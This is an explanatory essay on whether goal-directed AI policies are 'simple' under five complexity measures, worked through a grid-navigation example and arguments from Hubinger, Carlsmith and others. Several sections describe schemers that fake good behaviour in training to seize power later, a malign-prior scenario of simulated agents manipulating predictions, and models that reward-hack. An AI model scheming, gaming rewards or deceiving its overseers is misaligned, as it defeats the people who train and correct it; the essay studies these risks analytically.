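# Are Goal-Directed Policies Simple? How Five Complexity Measures Rank Maximizers, Heuristics and Instruction-Followers

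## What does it mean to call a policy simple?

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Developers rarely write policies by hand. Instead, they train a neural network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the network's many adjustable numbers, called weights, in small steps until its outputs score well. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for what happens after the agent acts, and SGD usually takes its policy-gradient form. The agent tries some actions, and each update makes an action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it.

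One long-running argument about AI risk goes roughly as follows. Training favours simple policies. Policies that pursue a goal are simple, because a goal plus a method for reaching it takes little room to describe. So training will tend to produce systems that pursue goals, and perhaps not the goals their developers had in mind. This argument depends on what "simple" means. Researchers have used the word for short programs, compact weights, small circuits, functions that a large share of random weight settings compute, and functions whose output changes slowly as the input changes. A policy with one of these properties need not have the others.

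### Why reward leaves the question open

Simplicity enters the argument because many different policies can earn the same reward in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations that this matters. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles to the end of the level, but mostly ignored the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards throughout training, and SGD had produced "go right". Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents get it much more often, as one would expect, since the two policies earn different rewards in those levels.

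The same thing happens with language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always labeled A. The model learned to choose answers by position, even though every answer key was correct.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, made the condition exact. Take an intended goal and a proxy for it. A training level fails to distinguish them if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. On such levels a proxy-pursuing policy has zero regret, regret being the gap between the best achievable expected reward and the reward the policy earns. They also proved that a few distinguishing levels may not help. If training only gets within some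 margin of the optimum, and distinguishing levels are rarer than that margin, then a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still pass as near-optimal. (Their theorem establishes that this can happen. It isn't a claim about how often SGD ends up there.)

The number of tied candidates is usually enormous. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) calculate in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that if there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs, then k^(n−m) functions agree with everything seen so far. With 19 inputs, 19 outputs and three observations, about 288 quintillion functions remain. On any unseen input, these functions split evenly among the k outputs, so a learner with no preference among them does no better than chance.

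The inductive bias is whatever selects one solution from among those that already fit the data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes inductive bias in this sense from regularization, where a learner gives up some fit in exchange for lower complexity. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what trained AIs will pursue, combines inductive bias with the effect of reward. In its model, a pattern of cognition gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces gets it selected, and implicit priors determine what selection leaves open. Because several quite different motivations would earn maximal reward, much depends on the priors.

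### Five policies on a grid

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses an environment small enough to count every placement and policy, an open 11 by 11 grid with one agent and one target. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into the outer wall. The agent can be on any of the 121 cells and the target on any of the other 120, which makes 121 × 120 = 14,520 placements. A deterministic policy picks one of the four moves for each placement, so there are 4^14,520 deterministic policies.

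Here are five policies for this grid, or for slight extensions of it.

- A always heads for the top-left corner, wherever the target is. It goes up until it reaches the top row, then left.
- B compares coordinates. If the target is in another row, B steps up or down towards it; if the target is in the same row, B steps left or right towards it.
- C searches. It simulates sequences of moves, shortest first, until one of them reaches the target, and then makes the first move of that sequence. Among equally short routes it takes the one that gets its vertical moves done first.
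- D looks its move up in a table of local rules, such as "agent in the bottom row, target on the right edge: go right". The rules give good moves wherever training tested them, but no rule follows from any other.
- E goes to whichever of k objects an instruction names. Its input therefore includes the instruction and the positions of all k objects.

Suppose the target is always in the top-left corner during training. Only 120 placements then occur, and A and B make the same move in all of them. They make different moves in 7,810 of the other 14,400 placements. CoinRun is a larger example of the same situation.

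B and C never differ on the open grid, because the tie-breaking clause ensures that they make the same choice among equally short routes. There are 184,756 such routes from one corner to the opposite one. A version of C that preferred horizontal moves would differ from B in 12,100 placements, which are all those where the agent and target share neither row nor column. With the same tie-breaking, B and C are one function computed by two algorithms, so no amount of training on the open grid can separate them by reward.

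The ties matter for D as well. In each of those 12,100 placements two moves are equally good, so even a training run that covered the entire grid would leave 2^12,100 deterministic policies with zero regret. B's way of choosing between the two moves follows a pattern, and D's doesn't. (A table that copied B's choice every time would be B's function again, by a third algorithm. D is not that table.)

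If we scatter walls at random over the grid, B walks until a wall blocks its next step. It then keeps trying that step, because it has no memory and its observation never changes. C goes around the wall if there is a way around, provided its simulated moves obey the rule that walls block movement. B and C are therefore the same function on every placement of the open grid but different functions on the walled one, where it makes a practical difference which of them SGD produced.

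### Maximizers, bundles and instruction-followers

C is a coherent maximizer, a policy produced by searching over actions for the one that best serves a single represented goal. D is a heuristic bundle, a policy made of many local rules, each triggered by particular situations, with no single represented goal. E is an instruction-follower, a policy that reads its target from an instruction in its input rather than having it fixed in its weights. This definition specifies only where the target comes from, so E could pursue it using either B's comparison or C's search.

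A and B are hard to classify. Each consists of a couple of local rules, so each is a very small bundle of heuristics. But anyone watching A would say it was trying to reach the corner, and anyone watching B on the open grid would say it was trying to reach the target. Whether they count as maximizers depends on whether the word should describe behaviour or mechanism.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) consider both options in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. On the behavioural approach, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it optimizes for that goal predicts its actions well. By that standard, B and C are equally goal-directed on the open grid. The mechanistic approach looks for the goal in the system's internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard think neither approach yields an objective measure, partly because a goal can always be described more finely. For example,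 a mouse that goes for the cheese might be after this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger.

A worse problem with a purely behavioural definition is that it is too easy to satisfy. As *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out in a note, any agent maximizes some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to exactly the actions it takes and 0 to everything else. So even D would count as a maximizer. The definition by search rules this out, but we have to look inside a network to find out whether it applies. It also doesn't resolve the granularity worry, which would arise for a C that had only ever met targets in the corner.

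Real systems may well mix the types. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether advanced AIs would fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, takes seriously the possibility that a "tangled kludge of local heuristics" implements a model's goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* cites a model from Anthropic's research that cheated to get reward in coding tasks but behaved well in chat. Developers mostly aim for systems that follow the instructions they get in each context. A system could search in some situations, act from habit in others, and only sometimes take its target from an instruction.

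### What exactly gets the score

Someone who calls a trained network's policy simple could be describing its function, its algorithm or its weights. The function is the input-output behaviour, which for A to D on the open grid is a list of 14,520 moves. The algorithm is the procedure that computes the function. The weights are the numbers that implement the algorithm in a particular network.

None of these determines the next. B and C show that different algorithms can compute the same function. Different weight settings can also implement the same algorithm. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections rearranges the weights without changing the computation. In practice, Elliott and colleagues saw the complexity of their agents' weights drift down late in training while the policy hardly changed.

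The five measures score these things as follows.

- Program length, in the form of Kolmogorov complexity (K), is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces the policy on a fixed universal computer, and it scores the function.
- Weight description length is the number of bits it takes to write down a network's weights precisely enough to preserve its behaviour, and it scores the weights.
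- Circuit size is the number of logic gates in the smallest loop-free circuit that computes the policy, and it scores the function.
- Parameter-space volume is the share of randomly drawn weight settings that implement the policy, and it scores the function by way of the weights.
- A spectral measure records how much of the policy lies in high-frequency components, where small changes to the input alter the output, and it scores the function.

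Program length and circuit size can measure either a function or an algorithm. For a function, they are the minimum over all programs or circuits that compute it. But people also talk about the length of one given program or the size of one given circuit, which measures an algorithm. Carlsmith calls one measure of this second kind re-writing simplicity and attributes it to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. It is how long the code would be if the algorithm that a network's weights implement were rewritten in a language like Python. Carlsmith contrasts it with parameter simplicity, which is about how many parameters the network itself uses to encode the algorithm. He often works with parameter simplicity, on the grounds that it avoids an arbitrary choice of programming language and that parameters are a resource SGD actually has to deal with.

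Any measure of the function alone must therefore give B and C the same score on the open grid. A claim that SGD would favour the planner over the coordinate comparison there, or the reverse, is about algorithms or weights, and evidence about functions won't support it.

A policy's measured simplicity also depends on how much of the policy is scored. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that discussions of simplicity priors have usually considered the simplicity of a goal in isolation, not that of the whole configuration of weights that pursues it. For example, Carlsmith describes a toy analysis by Hubinger that adds up the complexity of a world model, an optimization procedure and a goal, and holds everything but the goal fixed. This is a reasonable way to compare two versions of C with different targets, but it doesn't work for comparing C with D, because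 D has no goal to score and the complexity of C's search procedure has to be counted.

### From a score to a prediction

Predicting which policy training will produce from complexity scores requires a rule that connects the two. The standard rule gives each policy a prior weight of 2^(−C), where C is its complexity in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. If two policies earn the same training reward, the odds in favor of getting the simpler policy are 2 to the power of the difference in bits. A one-bit difference gives odds of 2 to 1, ten bits give 1,024 to 1, and a hundred bits give about 10^30 to 1.

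Program length depends on the choice of universal computer. The usual reply is that changing computers adds at most a constant, because any universal computer can imitate any other if given the right prefix. Carlsmith isn't sure when such constants can be ignored. Since each bit makes a factor-of-two difference, a constant of a few dozen bits could reverse a ranking. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that any individual hypothesis that is short in one encoding is long in some other encoding.

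The odds also apply to single policies, while most of the interesting claims are about types of policy. If 1,024 heuristic bundles are each ten bits longer than one maximizer, then together they are as probable as the maximizer. Spectral scores aren't measured in bits, so without a conversion they rank policies but don't give odds. SGD does not literally draw policies from a prior. Elliott and colleagues, whose theory concerns an idealized Bayesian learner, say nobody has yet worked out exactly how that learner relates to the solutions SGD finds. The halving rule is therefore a hypothesis about SGD, and it could be wrong for any or all of the five measures.

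At least, it could be wrong if the measure came first. But the rule also works in reverse. We can convert any probability p into a number of bits, log2(1/p), and call the more probable option "simpler". Ebtekar and colleagues observe that on this reading every prior is a simplicity bias, and the word becomes "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have". *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical study of the idealized prediction method that weights all computer programs by their length, makes the same point about predictors. Each predictor corresponds to some description length, and so to some simplicity bias.

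Carlsmith calls a hypothesis trivially simple when it counts as simpler only because it is more probable. If any of a thousand people in a town might be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is trivially simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" because it starts out more probable. Substantive simplicity requires a measure fixed independently of the probabilities. Without one, the claim that simpler options are more likely is true by definition.

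In the trivial version of the grid example, a researcher trains a thousand agents, finds that most of them behave like A, calls A simple for that reason, and then explains the result by saying that SGD favours simple policies. The explanation is empty because the researcher used the result itself to decide that A was simple. In the substantive version, the researcher works out the program lengths of A and B, predicts which of them SGD will find, and then trains the agents.

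Carlsmith complains that discussions of the topic are often "problematically vague" about which notion of simplicity they mean and how SGD is supposed to select for it. Carlsmith suspects that some of this vagueness rests on an unstated assumption, "simplicity realism", that simplicity is an objective thing which all the various metrics track imperfectly. If that assumption were true, the choice of metric would hardly matter. Carlsmith accepts that different metrics seem to agree in many cases, but doesn't assume that they must.

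Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a related objection to recent explanations of why neural networks generalize. Classical learning theory has theorems that connect good generalization to the limited flexibility of a whole class of models. The newer explanations instead cite a property of the single trained model, such as small weights or low Kolmogorov complexity, and call it simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for such properties. Their objection is to the claim that simple solutions generalize well, which arguments about what trained AIs will pursue don't need. Those arguments require that SGD find solutions that are simple by some measure fixed in advance, and that goal-directed policies be simple by the same measure.

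## Is a planner with a goal shorter to write down than a bundle of heuristics?

Most versions of the claim that goal-directed policies are simple are about program length, which is the measure that suits the claim best. A planner can be written in a few lines of code, while a long list of unrelated rules has no short form. The strength of this argument depends on the task, and on whether we measure the length of a description of the policy's behaviour or of the program that produces it.

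### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. For a policy on the open grid, x is the list of 14,520 moves.

Changing the universal computer from V to U increases an object's K by at most c bits, where c is the length of an interpreter for V that runs on U. This is the invariance theorem, and an interpreter in the other direction gives the matching bound. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) illustrates it with a version of Python in which the programmer must type every letter ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and repeat letters only in the one command that runs the quoted text as code.

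The theorem puts no limit on c. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that for any object, there is a language in which it has a one-character program. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes the choice of universal computer as a big open question with no answer in sight. Comparing two K values is therefore safe only when the gap between them is much larger than the constants that sensible languages would introduce.

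No general procedure computes K. If one existed, a short program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first with a K above a million. That program would itself be a description of the string in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the string's K. Any program that prints a string gives an upper bound on its K. Lower bounds mostly come from counting: there are fewer than 2^n programs shorter than n bits, so they can't describe every member of a much larger collection.

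The Solomonoff prior turns program lengths into probabilities. Each program of length ℓ gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), and an object gets the total weight of all the programs that output it. The shortest program contributes the largest single term, so the prior is close to the halving rule with K as the complexity. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) mentions a standard reply to the worry about the choice of computer, which is that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. This convergence helps less with policies than with ordinary prediction, because we want to know what a policy does in placements where training supplied no data.

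### The table and the search routine

Writing out D's table takes 2 bits for each placement, since there are four moves, and so 14,520 × 2 = 29,040 bits in all. C needs the rule for how moves change the agent's position, a loop through sequences of moves, a test for reaching the target, and a line that returns the first move. In a compact language that might be a few hundred bits. Let's say 300, and 100 for B, which only compares coordinates. (These are round guesses. Most of what follows depends only on B being shorter than C and both being far shorter than the table.)

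The 29,040 bits are an upper bound on D's complexity. If D never makes a bad move, a shorter program can work out the good moves for each placement and store one bit wherever there are two. There are 12,100 such placements, so this takes 12,100 bits plus the rule for finding good moves. Most flawless tables can't be described in many fewer bits. There are 2^12,100 of them and fewer than 2^12,090 programs shorter than 12,090 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a program that short. The shortest description of a flawless but patternless table therefore probably contains something like B or C, plus 12,100 bits recording which of the two good moves the table lists for each of those placements.

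By the halving rule, C is favoured over any particular flawless table by odds of roughly 2^11,800 to 1. But flawless tables as a group do much better than any one of them. There are 2^12,100 of them, and each has about 2^(−12,100) times the weight of the shared rule for finding good moves, so their combined weight is about the same as the rule's. That rule is only a little longer than B, so B's lead over the whole group is perhaps a few dozen bits. This lead matters little in practice, since all these policies walk straight to the target. The prior heavily penalizes being right without any such rule, because only one in 2^16,940 of all possible tables is flawless, and a program that filled in its table blindly would have only that chance of producing one.

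Random walls make the gap enormous because the policy's input must now include their layout. Any of the 119 cells without the agent or target may contain a wall, which gives 2^119 layouts for each placement of the agent and target, so a complete table takes about 2 × 10^40 bits. Each additional cell more than doubles the size of the table, while C stays the same length except for the few bits that state the grid's size.

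But comparing a planner with a complete table favours the planner about as much as any comparison could. A more realistic bundle might be B plus some patches, such as "if a wall blocks the vertical step, go sideways towards the target". Ten patches of 20 bits each would make B as long as C. The patched B would still get stuck in some layouts, and whether K favours C then depends on how much reward those layouts are worth.

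### The case for learned optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, used this kind of compression to argue that training might produce optimizers. They use "optimizer" to mean something close to a coherent maximizer, and they call a trained network of this kind a mesa-optimizer. They argue that some tasks need a very complex policy, and that training procedures tend to favour less complex solutions. A search routine, they say, is a highly compressed version of the policy it carries out, because it encodes how to find the policy's details instead of the details themselves.

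They expect the effect to be strongest in tasks that vary greatly in their details but share a common structure. Chess has a vast number of positions, but tree search guided by heuristics works in all of them. At the other extreme, a classifier trained on random noise has no structure to compress. Tic-tac-toe doesn't need an optimizer either, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly.

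Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training on a single maze could be enough to produce a policy that solves all mazes. If the maze is long and complicated, listing every turn takes more bits than a general maze-solver, so a strong enough preference for short programs might lead training to the solver. This wouldn't happen on the 11 by 11 grid, because a route that never revisits a cell has at most 120 moves. Listing them takes at most 240 bits, while C takes 300. C would be shorter only if the route exceeded 150 moves.

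They also give a toy model of why variety matters. Suppose training can apply P bits of optimization power in total, where one bit halves the set of candidates, and that the task consists of N situations that each need a completely different policy. A learned algorithm that applies x bits of its own in every situation uses up f(x) of training's budget. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Adding search therefore pays when x is greater than f(x)/N. For example, if 20 bits of search cost training 1,000 bits, search is worth having once there are more than 50 situations. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable assumptions. The open grid violates one of them, because its 14,520 placements don't need different policies. B's comparison covers them all.

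That is why B can be shorter than C there, and it is a counterexample to a claim that even some critics accept. The 2022 essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes that ordinary training selects for short programs when the amount of computation is fixed, but it grants that without computational limits the shortest program is always some form of explicit search. Its extreme example is a procedure that sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. The claim is plausible for tasks with no convenient shortcut but false for walking across an empty room.

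In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues for a broader idea of search, as a process that takes in a problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. Such a routine may well be longer than C, but it only has to be written once, whereas a bundle of heuristics needs new rules for every new sort of problem. The compression argument should therefore get stronger as the range of tasks grows, and it is weak for a network that only ever crosses an empty grid.

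K also doesn't fit the argument, because it depends only on behaviour. On the open grid B and C share a single K, of about 100 bits if B is the shortest program for their function, so C's behaviour counts as simple only because B would produce it too. Hubinger and colleagues insist that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. Hubinger explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP that when an optimizer and a set of heuristics behave identically in training, only an inductive bias that acts on their internals can decide between them. The relevant measure for the argument is therefore the length of the program that a network implements, which Carlsmith calls re-writing simplicity. On the open grid, B's program is 200 bits shorter than C's. Once there are walls, B no longer works, and C's program has to be compared with other ways of finding a path.

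### Measuring goal pursuit in bits

Description length can also help decide whether to call a system goal-directed. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) defines a device as a system described directly by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent as a system described by the goal that its outputs serve. It gives the two descriptions equal prior odds, then uses Bayes' rule to compare how well they predict what the system did.

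The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts to what is in front of it (six possibilities) and its own last move (four). That makes 24 contexts and 4^24 deterministic devices, so it takes 48 bits to name one. An agent heads for one of the four balloons, which takes 2 bits to name. The 48-bit figure overstates the length of a device's description, because the description only needs bits for contexts that actually come up. The first move in a new context takes 2 bits, as all four moves start out equally likely. If the system makes the same move the next time that context comes up, that takes 1.3 bits, and the time after that 1 bit.

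In one run the system went straight to the magenta balloon. Converted into bits, the device description of this behaviour had a length of 26.2 and the agent description 16.3. The difference of 9.9 bits gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of calling the system an agent. When the system ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was 26.0 bits long and the agent description 54.1, so the device description was shorter by about 28 bits.

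These figures leave out the planner. Orseau and colleagues solve the grid for each goal beforehand, and the agent description includes no bits for solving it or for knowing the map. Adding 300 bits for a planner would turn the agent's 9.9-bit lead into a 290-bit deficit, which only a much longer record of behaviour could overcome. They also note that a Solomonoff prior over devices already contains an interpreter for agents. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of that interpreter, so in terms of K the two kinds of description never differ by more than a constant.

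The method uses only behaviour, so it can't distinguish B from C on the open grid. Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence. They mention the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays well even without tree search. The network's mechanism is a huge list of weights, but describing it as an agent with the goal of winning at Go takes very few words.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, has proposed a definition that does charge for the goal. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some utility function U, and some set of prior beliefs, such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

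K(π′) ≥ K(U) + b + g

where b measures how far the beliefs depart from the Solomonoff prior. In other words, nobody can match π's performance with a program less than g bits longer than a description of the goal and the beliefs. This deals with the trivial utility function that assigns 1 to exactly the actions a policy takes. Describing that function takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so it leaves g close to zero.

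Grid policies get low scores. If describing the goal of reaching the target takes 50 bits and describing B takes 100, then g is at most 50 for that goal. C and a flawless D get the same score as B, since the formula depends only on how well a policy performs and the length of the shortest program that could match it. If a program can find the best policy for a goal, then "the best policy for this goal" is itself a short description of that policy, so g can be at most roughly the length of a planner. Only an uncomputable policy can have unlimited g. In another version of Kosoy's measure, which also counts computing time and memory, a policy can score highly because its goal is short to state but hard to achieve.

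### Which goal, and which planner?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even when a policy's behaviour has a short description, simplicity can't establish that the policy is a competent planner with a simple goal. They were studying how to infer human preferences from human behaviour, but the theorem applies to any policy.

They model an agent as a reward function R paired with a planner p that turns rewards into policies. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Every policy is compatible with at least three degenerate pairs.

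- The planner ignores its reward function and always outputs π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner greedily takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for exactly the actions π takes and 0 for all others.
- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for exactly the actions π takes and 0 for all others.

A short program can recover π from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than π. Each of the three degenerate pairs consists of π plus a short wrapper, so none is much more complex than π. All three are therefore within a constant of the simplest possible pair, provided the language can express these wrappers briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that adding a penalty for running time doesn't remove the problem.

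Another result is that flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner gives a pair of about the same complexity. B's moves on the open grid fit an agent that wants to reach the target and plans well, but they fit equally well an agent that wants to stay as far from the target as possible and always picks the worst plan for doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann give a more human example with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls. She may want Bob's money and be judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand.

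For humans, Armstrong and Mindermann argue (but don't prove) that the decomposition we would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify all our biases. The problem is less severe for an AI that plans nearly optimally. A description of C as a good search procedure with the target as its goal is about as long as a description of its behaviour on the walled grid, so this decomposition ties with the degenerate ones, but that still gives no reason to prefer it.

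Calling a policy "a maximizer with a simple goal" requires an assumption beyond simplicity. One could assume that the planner is competent, which rules out the sign-flipped reading but not the greedy planner whose reward function lists the policy's own moves. One could also examine the program that produces the policy. If Alice's program estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above a half, she is trying to win money, at least if the program's variables mean what their names suggest. This is evidence about the algorithm, which a low K for the behaviour can't provide.

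### Agents inside the shortest program

A stranger argument is that goal-directed agents dominate the Solomonoff prior itself. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in a 2016 blog post, and Xu later set it out in detail.

The prior ignores running time, so it gives weight to programs that simulate a whole universe and read their output off some part of it. Simple laws can generate very rich histories, and some of these would contain consequentialists, beings that act to bring about outcomes they prefer. These beings might work out that people in other universes use the Solomonoff prior to make important decisions. They could then make the part of their universe that supplies the output match what those people have observed so far. That would give their program weight in the predictions, and they could later change the output to sway decisions they cared about.

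Xu estimates that a universe with consequentialists takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify, based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule. The observations leading up to an important decision would amount to at least a million bytes, so on these numbers specifying the universe accounts for a negligible part of the total. Xu rejects the objection that a predictor that is accurate and then turns manipulative must be more complex than one that stays accurate. Xu argues that the change of behaviour needs no code of its own, because the simulated beings come up with it themselves.

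Others object that the prior is uncomputable. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist argues that beings inside a computer program therefore couldn't use it or simulate anyone who did. A comment under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) suggests limiting program length and running time, which makes the prior computable and preserves its main guarantee about prediction errors. Wyeth, a former sceptic, came to partly accept Christiano's view but kept many reservations. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the Solomonoff prior contributes little to the argument and that a more general argument could replace this one. If so, the malign prior argument provides little evidence about program length in particular.

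Carlsmith discusses a version closer to AI training, in which an unlimited search for the shortest program with the right outputs selects a schemer, an AI that fakes good behaviour to gain power later. Carlsmith doubts that such "unbounded theoretical arguments" deserve much weight, if any, and suspects that the original argument differs from the training case in important ways, such as whether the schemer might be simulating the person running the search. The objection about unboundedness seems strong, because a trained network performs a limited number of operations for each output, too few to simulate the history of a universe. The argument also needs a very long record to predict. B takes only about 12 bytes, and describing a universe at the bottom of Xu's range would take nearly that many, before adding anything needed to get the correct moves from it.

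### The ranking by program length

With the same round figures, plus a guess of 50 bits for A, the lengths are as follows.

| Policy | Open grid | Grid with random walls |
|---|---|---|
| A, go to the corner | about 50 bits | about 50 bits, but walls can stop it |
| B, compare coordinates | about 100 bits | about 100 bits, but walls can stop it |
| C, search | about 300 bits as a program, 100 as a function | about 300 bits |
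| D, table | about 12,000 bits if flawless, up to 29,040 otherwise | up to 2 × 10^40 bits |

"Always go up" would take perhaps ten bits to write down, fewer than any of the four, so a low K doesn't show that a policy has a goal. The ranking is informative only among policies that earn the reward.

C's lead over D on the open grid would survive a change of language that shifted the lengths by a few thousand bits. B's 200-bit lead over C might not. C's lead also depends on training covering enough different situations. When the target is always in the corner, only 120 placements occur, and a table for those takes 240 bits, which is less than C. (A is far shorter than either.)

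The largest numbers in the table depend on D's rules having no pattern. Heuristics produced by training always have one, in the sense that a program can reproduce the policy by running the training script and then the resulting network. Suppose 50,000 bytes of code train a chess network with a billion one-byte weights by having it play against itself. The network's policy then has a K of at most about 50,000 bytes, even if the network consists entirely of heuristics. Likewise, if the training script for the walled grid, its simulator and its random seed total 5,000 bits, no policy they produce can have a K much above 5,000 bits. C is therefore at most about 4,700 bits shorter than any bundle this training could produce, compared with about 10^40 bits in the table.

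## How many extra bits does it take to follow instructions rather than pursue a fixed goal?

The ranking by program length left out E, the instruction-follower, because E can share nearly all its code with another policy. If E uses C's search routine, the two programs differ only in the line that sets the target. The number of extra bits needed to follow instructions is then the difference in length between the two versions of that line.

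On the grid with k objects, both versions are short. A policy that always goes to object 7 has to store that number, which takes log2(k) bits, or 10 bits if there are 1,024 objects. E, the instruction-follower, stores no number but needs code that matches the instruction to an object, which might take 20 bits. E would then be 10 bits longer with 1,024 objects, but shorter with more than about a million.

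If the instructions vary during training, though, the policy that always goes to object 7 fails whenever the instruction names something else, so the two policies never compete. A policy with a fixed goal can perform as well as E only if following instructions serves that goal.

### Three ways to earn the same reward

Hubinger analyses rivals of this kind in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a 2022 talk. He assumes training so varied and adversarial that only a model that fully understands what its developers want can score well. Three classes of model then do equally well, and Hubinger explains them with an analogy about people who follow the Bible, which comes from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher.

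- Some models hold the intended goal itself. They resemble Jesus Christ, who simply wants what God wants.
- Some hold a pointer to the intended goal. They resemble Martin Luther, who wants to do whatever the Bible turns out to say.
- Some hold an unrelated long-term goal. They resemble Blaise Pascal, who would rather be doing something else but obeys in order to stay out of hell. Hubinger calls these models deceptively aligned. They are Carlsmith's schemers, which play along in training so that they can pursue their own goal later.

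Hubinger then splits the length of a model's algorithm into three parts:

total complexity = world model + optimization procedure + goal

All three classes need to understand the world equally well and be equally good at getting things done, so the first two terms cancel. A model that holds the intended goal pays for that goal in full. A model with a pointer pays for the shortest pointer that picks out the right thing in every situation that training tests. A schemer pays only for the simplest long-term goal available, such as paperclips or gold coins. It doesn't have to store what the developers want, because it can work that out from its world model whenever it runs. (This takes extra computation, so Hubinger thinks schemers lose on speed.)

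As an invented example, suppose the intended goal takes 10,000 bits to write out, a good pointer to it takes 500, and the simplest long-term goal takes 50. If the developers want something twice as complex, the intended goal takes 20,000 bits, the pointer probably takes slightly more than 500, and the simplest long-term goal still takes 50. That is why Hubinger ranks schemers simplest and expects their lead to grow with the complexity of the intended goal. Hubinger gives no figures, saying only that we are some unknown number of bits "underwater". A gap of ten bits might be easy to close by adjusting the training process, while a gap of 10,000 might require redesigning it.

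The pointer takes extra bits because short pointers tend to pick out the wrong thing. Hubinger's example is a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is a very short pointer to its mother but fails if a human raised the duckling. A pointer to the developers' wishes could similarly pick out the text on some computer, or the words of whoever sits in a particular chair. The model has to encode more each time training distinguishes one of these from what the developers meant.

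E is one of the pointer models, but its task is unusually easy because the instruction explicitly names an object. A request like "tidy up this code" specifies far less, and a model that carries it out well has to point to what the user meant.

### What a pointer costs

Carlsmith argues that a schemer's savings are tiny. One way to see this is to put a limit on what any concept costs. A model like GPT-4 has something like a trillion parameters (another word for weights). If at most 1% of them store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, then each concept takes at most

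(0.01 × 10^12) / 10^4 = 10^6

parameters. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save 999,999, or about a millionth of the model.

Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty, helpfulness and reward to play along. The relevant quantity is therefore the conditional complexity K(goal | world model), the length of the shortest program that outputs the goal given the world model as input. Carlsmith credits this point to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023). If the world model already contains the intended goal, the 10,000 bits in the example above shrink to the length of a pointer, so the difference between holding the goal and pointing to it mostly disappears.

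Pointing to a complex concept may not take many more bits than pointing to a simple one. Carlsmith imagines a database in which simple concepts come first. "Pleasure" takes 23 parameters to store and sits at location 15, while the Japanese aesthetic idea of wabi-sabi takes 10,000 parameters and sits at location 125,355. Writing down these locations takes about 4 and 17 bits, so wabi-sabi takes nearly 10,000 more parameters to store but only about 13 more bits to point to.

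Labels of 50 bits are enough to distinguish 2^50 (about 10^15) concepts. If the simplest goal that earns full reward without scheming has a label of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model.

Carlsmith thinks the argument for schemers is strongest when it relies on SGD having many goals to choose from. Almost any long-term goal will do for a schemer, so SGD can pick one that takes few bits to specify. Suppose the intended goal is at location 12,634 and some goals that would motivate scheming are among the first 100. The intended goal's location takes 14 bits to specify and a location in the first 100 takes at most 7, so picking one of the schemer's goals saves at least 7 bits.

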